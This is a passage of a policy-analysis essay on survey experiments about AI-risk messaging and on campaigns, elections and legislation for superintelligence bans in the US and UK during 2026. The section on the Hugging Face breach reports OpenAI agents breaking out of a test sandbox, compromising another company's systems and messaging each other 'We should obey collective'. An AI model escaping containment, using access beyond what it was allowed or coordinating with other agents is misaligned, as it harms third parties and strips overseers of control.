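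The experiments also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the main article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits. The AIMS survey allows a rough conversion into support for a ban, because Bullock and colleagues linked 1.6 points of perceived risk to almost a point of support for bans, both on seven-point scales. An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale covers 7 per cent of the range, which is 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. If a greater sense of risk caused support for bans at the AIMS rate, support would rise by:

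0.42 × (1 ÷ 1.6) ≈ 0.26 points

If answers have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is plausible for such a scale, this would turn about 6 per cent of people into supporters of a ban. The real effect is probably smaller. A dislike of new technology may lead people both to fear AI and to want it banned, so making someone more fearful may not raise their support for a ban as much as this estimate implies.

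A six-point increase would change little in the Data for Progress poll, where support would rise from 68 to 74 per cent. In the Politico poll, it would raise support for a pause from 48 per cent to a majority of 54 per cent. It could also decide a close state ballot measure if it lasted until the vote.

### Support for a pause

In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more capable than GPT-4, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed Americans about a pause. The nonprofit, which tries to make the public more aware of threats to humanity, asked whether the government should enforce a pause if companies didn't quickly adopt one themselves. Its *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that 22 per cent answered "yes", rising to 35 per cent after respondents read an article or watched a video about AI's dangers.

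The 13-point rise in "yes" answers matched the fall in "no" answers, from 44 to 31 per cent, while "maybe" stayed at 34 per cent. Some people may have moved from "no" to "maybe" as others moved from "maybe" to "yes". Nearly two-thirds still didn't clearly support the pause just after seeing a warning.

Support was highest among people who saw interviews with Gary Marcus on CNBC (52 per cent) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN (44 per cent), both of whom argued for the pause itself. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, produced the largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction, 11 points compared with 9 for each interview, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*. This weakly suggests that campaigners who want support for a particular law should argue for that law as well as describing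 the danger, but only 50 people saw each item and the margins of error are wide.

Fox News's coverage worked less well, and the share answering "yes" to a voluntary pause fell among people who saw it. The Observatory suggests that trust explains the difference. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two Fox items. But the items also differed in content and length. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and one reader of the study pointed out that its users lean heavily Democratic. Fox viewers might well have reacted differently to their own channel.

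An earlier study of 500 American and Dutch participants, the Existential Risk Observatory's *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, found a similar effect on fear. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

A live event at Harvard produced nearly the same change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people from an audience of about 180. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

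| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, which is encouraging for public education because most voters are also new to the subject. The fall among experts comes from only two people. But few ordinary voters would choose to spend an evening on this subject, and 93 per cent of the matched participants agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares also helped to assess his own talk, and the survey had no question about a law.

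### Arguments together with their objections

Public education that presents both sides may move opinion much less than a warning does. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran a series of informal polls with about 570 participants in all. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would destroy or disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that estimates in the main poll rose by only 1.3 points on average.

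In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of the people polled, 21 then lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. The sample was tiny, but when later polls left out the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

As a control, AI Impacts included an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, which is no reason to fear extinction. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, which should worry anyone who designs such messages. The argument that experts take the danger seriously did worst at raising estimates of the risk. It gave 5 per cent as an example of experts' estimates, which may have sounded reassuring because the average participant had started at 24 per cent.

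People also seem to like contradictory messages when they see them one at a time. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, a survey report, found positive average reactions to statements that AI is dangerous, that its ethical problems matter more than speculative harms, and that developers should speed it up to gain its benefits. An experiment with a single message can therefore overstate its effect in a real campaign, where opponents can advertise too.

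Balanced teaching might still affect policy by moving people from supporting a ban towards supporting a conditional gate. A question that offers only a pause or no pause wouldn't show that change.

### Warnings about jobs and children

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject altogether. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

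This method ranks messages but can't show that any of them works, because there was no group without messages. The top-ranked message might make someone only slightly more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A randomized experiment supports that caution. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform work, ranging from 2026 to 2060, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or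 a universal basic income.

Heinrich and Witko (2024), whose work Bullock and colleagues cite, found instead that describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. Voters may see regulation as a more natural response to that threat than a basic income.

Even a successful campaign about jobs or children might not lead to a capability ceiling. Trippenbach and colleagues hope such a campaign would make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for structural measures. But a legislator could satisfy worried parents with age limits for chatbots, without restricting what developers train.

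### Choosing between kinds of regulation

The largest recent experiment varied the policies people evaluated rather than the information they received. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary independently and at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

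The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each.

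The 12-point gap understates how people choose when safety and innovation compete directly. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. All of the difference came from the other 57 per cent, where the gap must have been:

12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points

In a direct comparison, about 60 per cent of people would therefore choose the proposal for safety and 40 per cent the one for innovation, though the innovation proposal's other features would attract some of that 40 per cent.

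The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to rule out chance. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference between them. An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would therefore start with less public support for international rules than one between Britain and Brazil, for example.

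Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test a ban, a compute cap or a pause. "Strengthening people's safety against AI harms" could describe a capability ceiling or a warning label, and it mentions no downside. Even the less popular proposals got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so participants seem to have liked almost any regulation. Someone drafting a ceiling can learn from this that presenting it as a safety measure helps, but not how many supporters it would lose by including a 20-year prison sentence.

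### Learning about AI

AI courses could affect opinion differently from warnings. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it, even though they tend to think it less capable and less ethical. They are also more likely to find it magical and to feel awe at what it does.

A course that makes AI seem less magical might therefore make people less eager to use it, but it wouldn't necessarily make them want to limit it. A person who understands how a chatbot predicts the next word may rely on it less for medical advice and also find superintelligence less believable.

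Using AI seems to make people like it more. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Direct experience of generative AI improved participants' attitudes to it and did not make them feel more at risk. It also increased their support for progressive social policy, so their better opinion of the technology did not come with less demand for government action. National programmes that hand out AI tools, such as Estonia's, are more like this experiment than like a warning about extinction.

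Neither study measured support for limits on AI capabilities, and there seems to be no trial that follows students through a whole AI course and then asks them about such limits. One would be fairly easy to run. Where a course has more applicants than places, a university could choose students by lot and survey all applicants, including those not admitted.

Some evidence also comes from deliberative panels. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss AI, and surveyed them before and after. The questions covered how chatbots should behave, such as how human they should seem. A panel on capability ceilings could use the same method, with a control group that answered the questions without joining the discussion.

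### Fading effects

The Existential Risk Observatory's studies of media coverage measured opinion right after people saw the message. For later opinion, its first study relies on earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect lasts.

Experiments on other subjects have found effects that last for very different lengths of time. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles still influenced their readers' policy views a month later. In a 2011 study of a Texas governor's race, Gerber and colleagues found that television advertisements had a large effect that mostly disappeared within a week or so. Reading an argument may have a longer-lasting effect than seeing a short advertisement, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

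If half of the Observatory's 13-point effect on support for a pause lasted, 6.5 points would remain. A campaign that reached one voter in five would then raise national support by about 1.3 points, less than most polls can detect. For a larger effect, campaigns would have to repeat the message or reach far more people.

News events do both without anyone paying for it. Since 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked samples of about 300 Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who mention AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. The latest rise of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7, so it is probably real. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents with runaway agents caused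 it, but a series of surveys can't separate those causes.

### Party leaders

Voters will also hear from politicians they trust. In a 2023 study of 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave some participants arguments and evidence, told others where Donald Trump or Joe Biden stood, and gave others both. The position of their own party's leader often moved people more than the arguments did. But people who knew that their leader disagreed were still about as open to the arguments as everyone else.

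The two effects are therefore roughly additive. If a message raised Republican support for a ceiling by 6 points and news of President Trump's opposition lowered it by 10, support would fall by 4 points instead of 10. Education would still be worthwhile, but the ceiling's supporters might gain more from one prominent Republican ally.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted much the same from AI regulation. This is encouraging for supporters of limits, but the proposals in their study didn't name any politician or party. Deliberation may weaken party loyalty. In the 2019 experiment America in One Room, about 500 voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other issues, and the two parties' supporters moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

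### From opinion to action

In the Observatory's study of the six-month pause, people said they had become more likely to vote in a referendum on it, by up to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. But answering a survey takes seconds and doesn't commit people to anything. There was no referendum, and American federal law doesn't provide for one. A better test would record whether people sign a real petition or write to their representative.

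Such tests need large samples because few people act. If 2 per cent of a control group would write to Congress and a message raised this to 3 per cent, researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Yet the effect would be valuable to a campaign, since it would bring in 50 per cent more letters from the same number of people.

### A trial of support for a ban

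| Study | Participants | Comparison | Policy it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Control group | AI policies and a petition, not reported in the main article |
| Existential Risk Observatory | About 300 | Same people before and after | Six-month pause |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Same people before and after | None |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 | Random groups with different forecasts | Retraining and basic income |
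| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 | Random groups | Social policy |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 | Proposals with random features | Aim, author and reach of AI regulation |

A direct test of support for a ban would combine the methods of several of these studies. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about AI's risks, its benefits, both, or an unrelated subject. Half of each group would also learn where their party's leaders stood. Everyone would then choose among an outright ban, a compute cap, a conditional gate, a waiting period, and no limit, with the main drawbacks of each stated in the question. After a month, the researchers would interview everyone again and invite them to write to their representative.

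To detect a 5-point difference in support between two groups with 80 per cent probability, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 across all four. If half of the effect faded within a month, the trial would have to detect a difference of only 2.5 points. That would take four times as many people, so about 25,600 would have to return for the second interview. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited more than half that many people, but they had to interview each person only once.

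## Campaigns, incidents and votes

By early December 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain had introduced bans on superintelligence, but neither country had enacted one. Most of the sponsors had formed their views before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach brought them attention and strengthened their argument, but they still lacked the votes to pass a ban. President Trump also says he will veto what a Democratic Congress sends him.

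### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill, works mainly through private meetings. Its staff explain to legislators why superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask them to sign a public statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that about three full-time staff began this work in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

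Of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign, 48.5 per cent signed after a meeting. But there was no comparison group, and a politician who agrees to discuss extinction is probably easier to persuade than one who ignores the invitation. lgonza also discloses belonging to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. The campaign could get better evidence by inviting politicians in random order and comparing those it had met to those still waiting.

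An experiment on another subject suggests that information can change how legislators vote. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent a random half of New Mexico's state representatives a poll of their own constituents on a spending proposal. Those who received it were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI, by contrast, mostly tells legislators what experts fear.

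Signing the statement also committed politicians to fairly little. It called superintelligence a threat to national and global security but asked only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". In September, ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). If most of them had also signed the statement, roughly three-quarters of the campaign's Westminster supporters were willing to support a ban.

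The general public did little of this work. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza credits those emails with five to ten signatures. Mass pressure has achieved more in other British campaigns, such as Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. That campaign began in 2005 and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years later. It had up to 20 staff working on Parliament, and most voters already knew about climate change.

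In about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of the US Congress, roughly 3 per cent of the total, and staff in more than 90 offices. Worldwide, it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). These figures do not link the briefings to the Sanders–Casar bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sanders held his own briefing for colleagues, with outside experts, the week before he introduced the bill.

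Companies have much better access to ministers than ControlAI does. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters in Britain between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI was therefore mostly persuading backbenchers, who can't put a bill on the government's timetable. The count doesn't prove undue influence, because ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

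### Open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its supporters were an unusually broad group, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. *Cheat sheet*, an undated guide for volunteer lobbyists, puts the total at more than 136,000 signatures. More people than that wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask in Britain alone, and writing a letter takes more effort than signing a web page.

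No legislature acted directly on the statement, but it may have helped make a ban respectable on the right as well as the left, since Sanders and Bannon both attended an AI conference shortly before the September bill. The bill is stricter than the statement, which would allow the ban to end eventually.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, had fewer signatories but probably more influence on the bill's sponsors. It warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Sanders quoted that passage when he announced his ban and said more than 1,000 scientists at the top companies had signed, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Employees know the technology and have money at stake, so critics can't easily dismiss their warnings as ignorance or hype.

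However, signing that letter didn't amount to endorsing a ban. A smaller number of employees did endorse one under their own names, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this late in the month, and within days Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill. The bill would also introduce government-accredited auditors and a new official to oversee AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The quickest response in Congress was bipartisan and relied more on oversight than on a ceiling.

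Sanders made the breach central to his case. His announcement on 3 September opened with messages the agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective." According to MeriTalk (2026), his office said the law was necessary because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers. The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, presented its claims about AI hacking as something "we have learned" over the past few months.

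Still, the main sponsors were already concerned about AI before the breach. Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that Sanders wanted AI slowed down in December 2025, when he spoke mostly about jobs. Lieu signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and was then the only sitting legislator in the world to have done so. In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems in March 2026, six months before he introduced his ban.

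Peers had raised the subject earlier. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records one urging the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records another recalling Baroness Harding's comparison with the 14-day limit on embryo research, which also came before the technology it restricted.

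Polls don't show a jump in support that could explain the September bills:

| Period | Polls | Steps by legislators |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 63% say regulation should prevent superintelligence (YouGov) | Lieu signs a statement on extinction risk |
| Autumn 2025 | Just under two-thirds support an immediate pause (Bryson Gillette) | Sanders calls for a slowdown in December |
| January–June 2026 | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly (Pew) | Lords debates; Sanders's data-centre bill; Sobel's emergency powers |
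| Late July 2026, after the disclosure | – | Lieu–Moran bill |
| September–October 2026 | 68% support a pause and a ban (Data for Progress); 64% say AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | Bans introduced in Parliament and Congress |

The questions differ, but support for limits was already high three years before the breach. Attention changed more, as the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose by 10 points over about the same period. The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments "policy windows", in which people who already have a proposal use an event to get others to consider it. This fits the record well, since campaigns and earlier warnings had prepared the sponsors before the breach gave them an opportunity.

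The timing may have other explanations. Congress was two months from an election, and Burnham had taken office only in July. Potential presidential candidates for 2028 were also releasing AI plans. Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

Burnham's own change of position shows the effect of an incident more clearly. In September his government declined to support Sobel's bill. On 30 November, days after a cyberattack disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions, he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the attackers used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes a commentator who attributes the change to the attack and a letter from the government's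 AI Security Institute. The letter was a kind of education, but it came from his own officials and reached him while he was dealing with the attack.

### The opposition

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a popular California AI safety bill, in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Newsom argued that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

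Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, but the new law left out the earlier bill's bar on releasing dangerous models. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar bar before Governor Hochul signed it. Both governors are Democrats, so a Democratic majority in Congress doesn't guarantee support for a ceiling.

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. In Ohio, AI firms put millions of dollars into both parties' races, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

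Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, the most any individual has ever contributed in one election cycle. Not all of that should be counted as spending against AI limits, because Musk has many other political aims and the Los Angeles Times names him among the industry leaders at odds with Trump over government oversight.

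The spending did not prevent large Republican losses, but money may matter more after an election, when few voters are watching. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with congressional offices. Senior officials attended at least three times as often when the group revealed that the people coming were donors. A company that can get a definition changed in committee doesn't need to win a public argument about ceilings.

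Anthropic's lobbying has drawn criticism of this kind. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe, according to Common Dreams (2026). Bullock said he would change his mind if Anthropic put significant resources into a strong federal bill like the one Amodei described in November.

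The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, objects to ceilings on principle. Its 2023 guidelines for AI regulation advise lawmakers to regulate particular sectors rather than AI as a whole, and to let AI systems do whatever the law allows people to do. A ban on exceeding human ability breaks both rules. ITIF's approach works well for a loan application or a driverless car, where a court can award the victim compensation and the company can fix the product. It is little help with an irreversible disaster, though critics of ceilings mostly doubt that AI will cause one.

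Trump's opposition matters most because he can block legislation on his own. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that he told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The same month, he posted that the only guardrail necessary for AI was a strong and smart president.

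### The midterms and the data-centre votes

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Associated Press race calls reported in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They took seven Senate seats from Republicans. Voters were mainly angry about high prices, the Iran war and corruption, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*.

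In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Unlike most polls on AI, this one covered votes people had just cast. But it combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

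Voters also decided local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a complete count of 41 measures in 10 states. Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of the votes, while Harwood, North Dakota, rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects. Early reports, published before all the votes were counted, mentioned 45 measures, of which 33 had passed. Other counts differ slightly because they define the measures differently or cover the whole year.

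In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders used a count of 46 victories in 47 communities to support his case for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports. The votes are weak evidence for his case because the main concerns were power demand, water, noise and land use. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems. Building the data centre elsewhere would settle many such complaints.

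Most of the measures would also hardly restrict what AI can do. Many apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. A centre of exactly 25 megawatts could run about 25,000 H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would reach the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause in less than 12 days:

10^25 ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

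A town can therefore keep out a huge data centre and still host a training run that the bill would stop. The new limits may even help companies that already have data centres. National Law Review expects existing sites to face less competition and charge higher rents.

The towns weren't a random sample of the country either, because such votes happen where opponents are already organised. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, organisers needed 212 valid signatures to get a measure on the ballot and submitted 229, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. ControlAI says on its American page that it doesn't support data-centre moratoriums, because they don't deal with the risk of extinction.

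The votes do show that the industry can lose despite its money. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, which has an interest in making the gap look large. Sherrod Brown also won a Senate seat in Ohio after making opposition to data centres central to his campaign. Other politicians may conclude that opposing AI companies wins elections, and some could then support a ceiling that their voters haven't asked for.

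### The path through Congress

The Sanders–Casar bill will expire with the present Congress on 3 January 2027, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it that month. The Standard (2026) reports that the current versions are in the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee. Democrats will chair both, but a chair can decline to schedule a bill. Robert Garcia, who expects to lead the House committee, responded to the election result by telling the Trump administration to "LAWYER UP", so investigations may take up much of his committee's time.

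If the bill gets out of committee, the House is the easier chamber. NBC projected at least 255 Democratic seats, according to NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026), so the party could lose 37 of its members and still have the 218 votes it needs. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported an early count of at least 54 Democratic seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided.

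Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes | Republicans needed if one Democrat in ten votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 6 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 13 | 18 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 35 | 61 |

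Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, the override would still need the votes of more than a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a fifth of House Republicans. Democrats are unlikely to be unanimous, since the bill probably outlaws some models already in use and few Democrats have said how they would vote. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but that would only get the bill to Trump sooner.

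In his first term, Trump vetoed ten bills and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill. Large majorities in both parties supported that bill because it paid for the armed forces. A narrow AI provision might pass as part of a similar package. Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", NPR reports. The Lieu–Moran bill already has a Republican sponsor, and Casar hopes his "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement will attract others. Both bills seem more likely than the full ban to become law before 2029.

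If the president supported a ban, Congress would not need to override a veto, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Even if Democrats kept all their seats in 2028, they would need a few Republican votes or a change to the Senate's rules.

### The path through Parliament

Sobel's bill faces fewer formal obstacles, but the government controls nearly all of them. He introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general purpose, was due on Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, MPs' bills share a few hours of debate, and those from the annual ballot usually come first. When time runs out, a single MP can postpone any remaining bill by calling "Object".

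Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs doing this to one bill after another, including the Climate and Nature Bill. The campaign for that bill has won over 192 MPs since 2020, far more than ControlAI has. Opponents can also talk until time runs out, and to stop them, supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote to end the debate. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters in May were MPs, so fewer than 50 of them could have voted.

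Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes. But Britain has no equivalent of the 60-vote rule or the presidential veto. Labour won a large Commons majority in 2024, so if Burnham adopted the bill, he could probably get it through the Commons within months. The House of Lords could delay the bill but not normally stop it.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government ruled out supporting the ban but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Burnham has since made AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as the signatories of the September letter had asked. One of the four principles of his proposed "Manchester Compact" is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need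 to draw a line in the sand*. A law could turn that principle into a conditional gate by forbidding developers to train a more capable model until they had shown that they could control the last one. So far the compact commits nobody to stopping, and the summit where Burnham hopes to sign it is not until November 2027.
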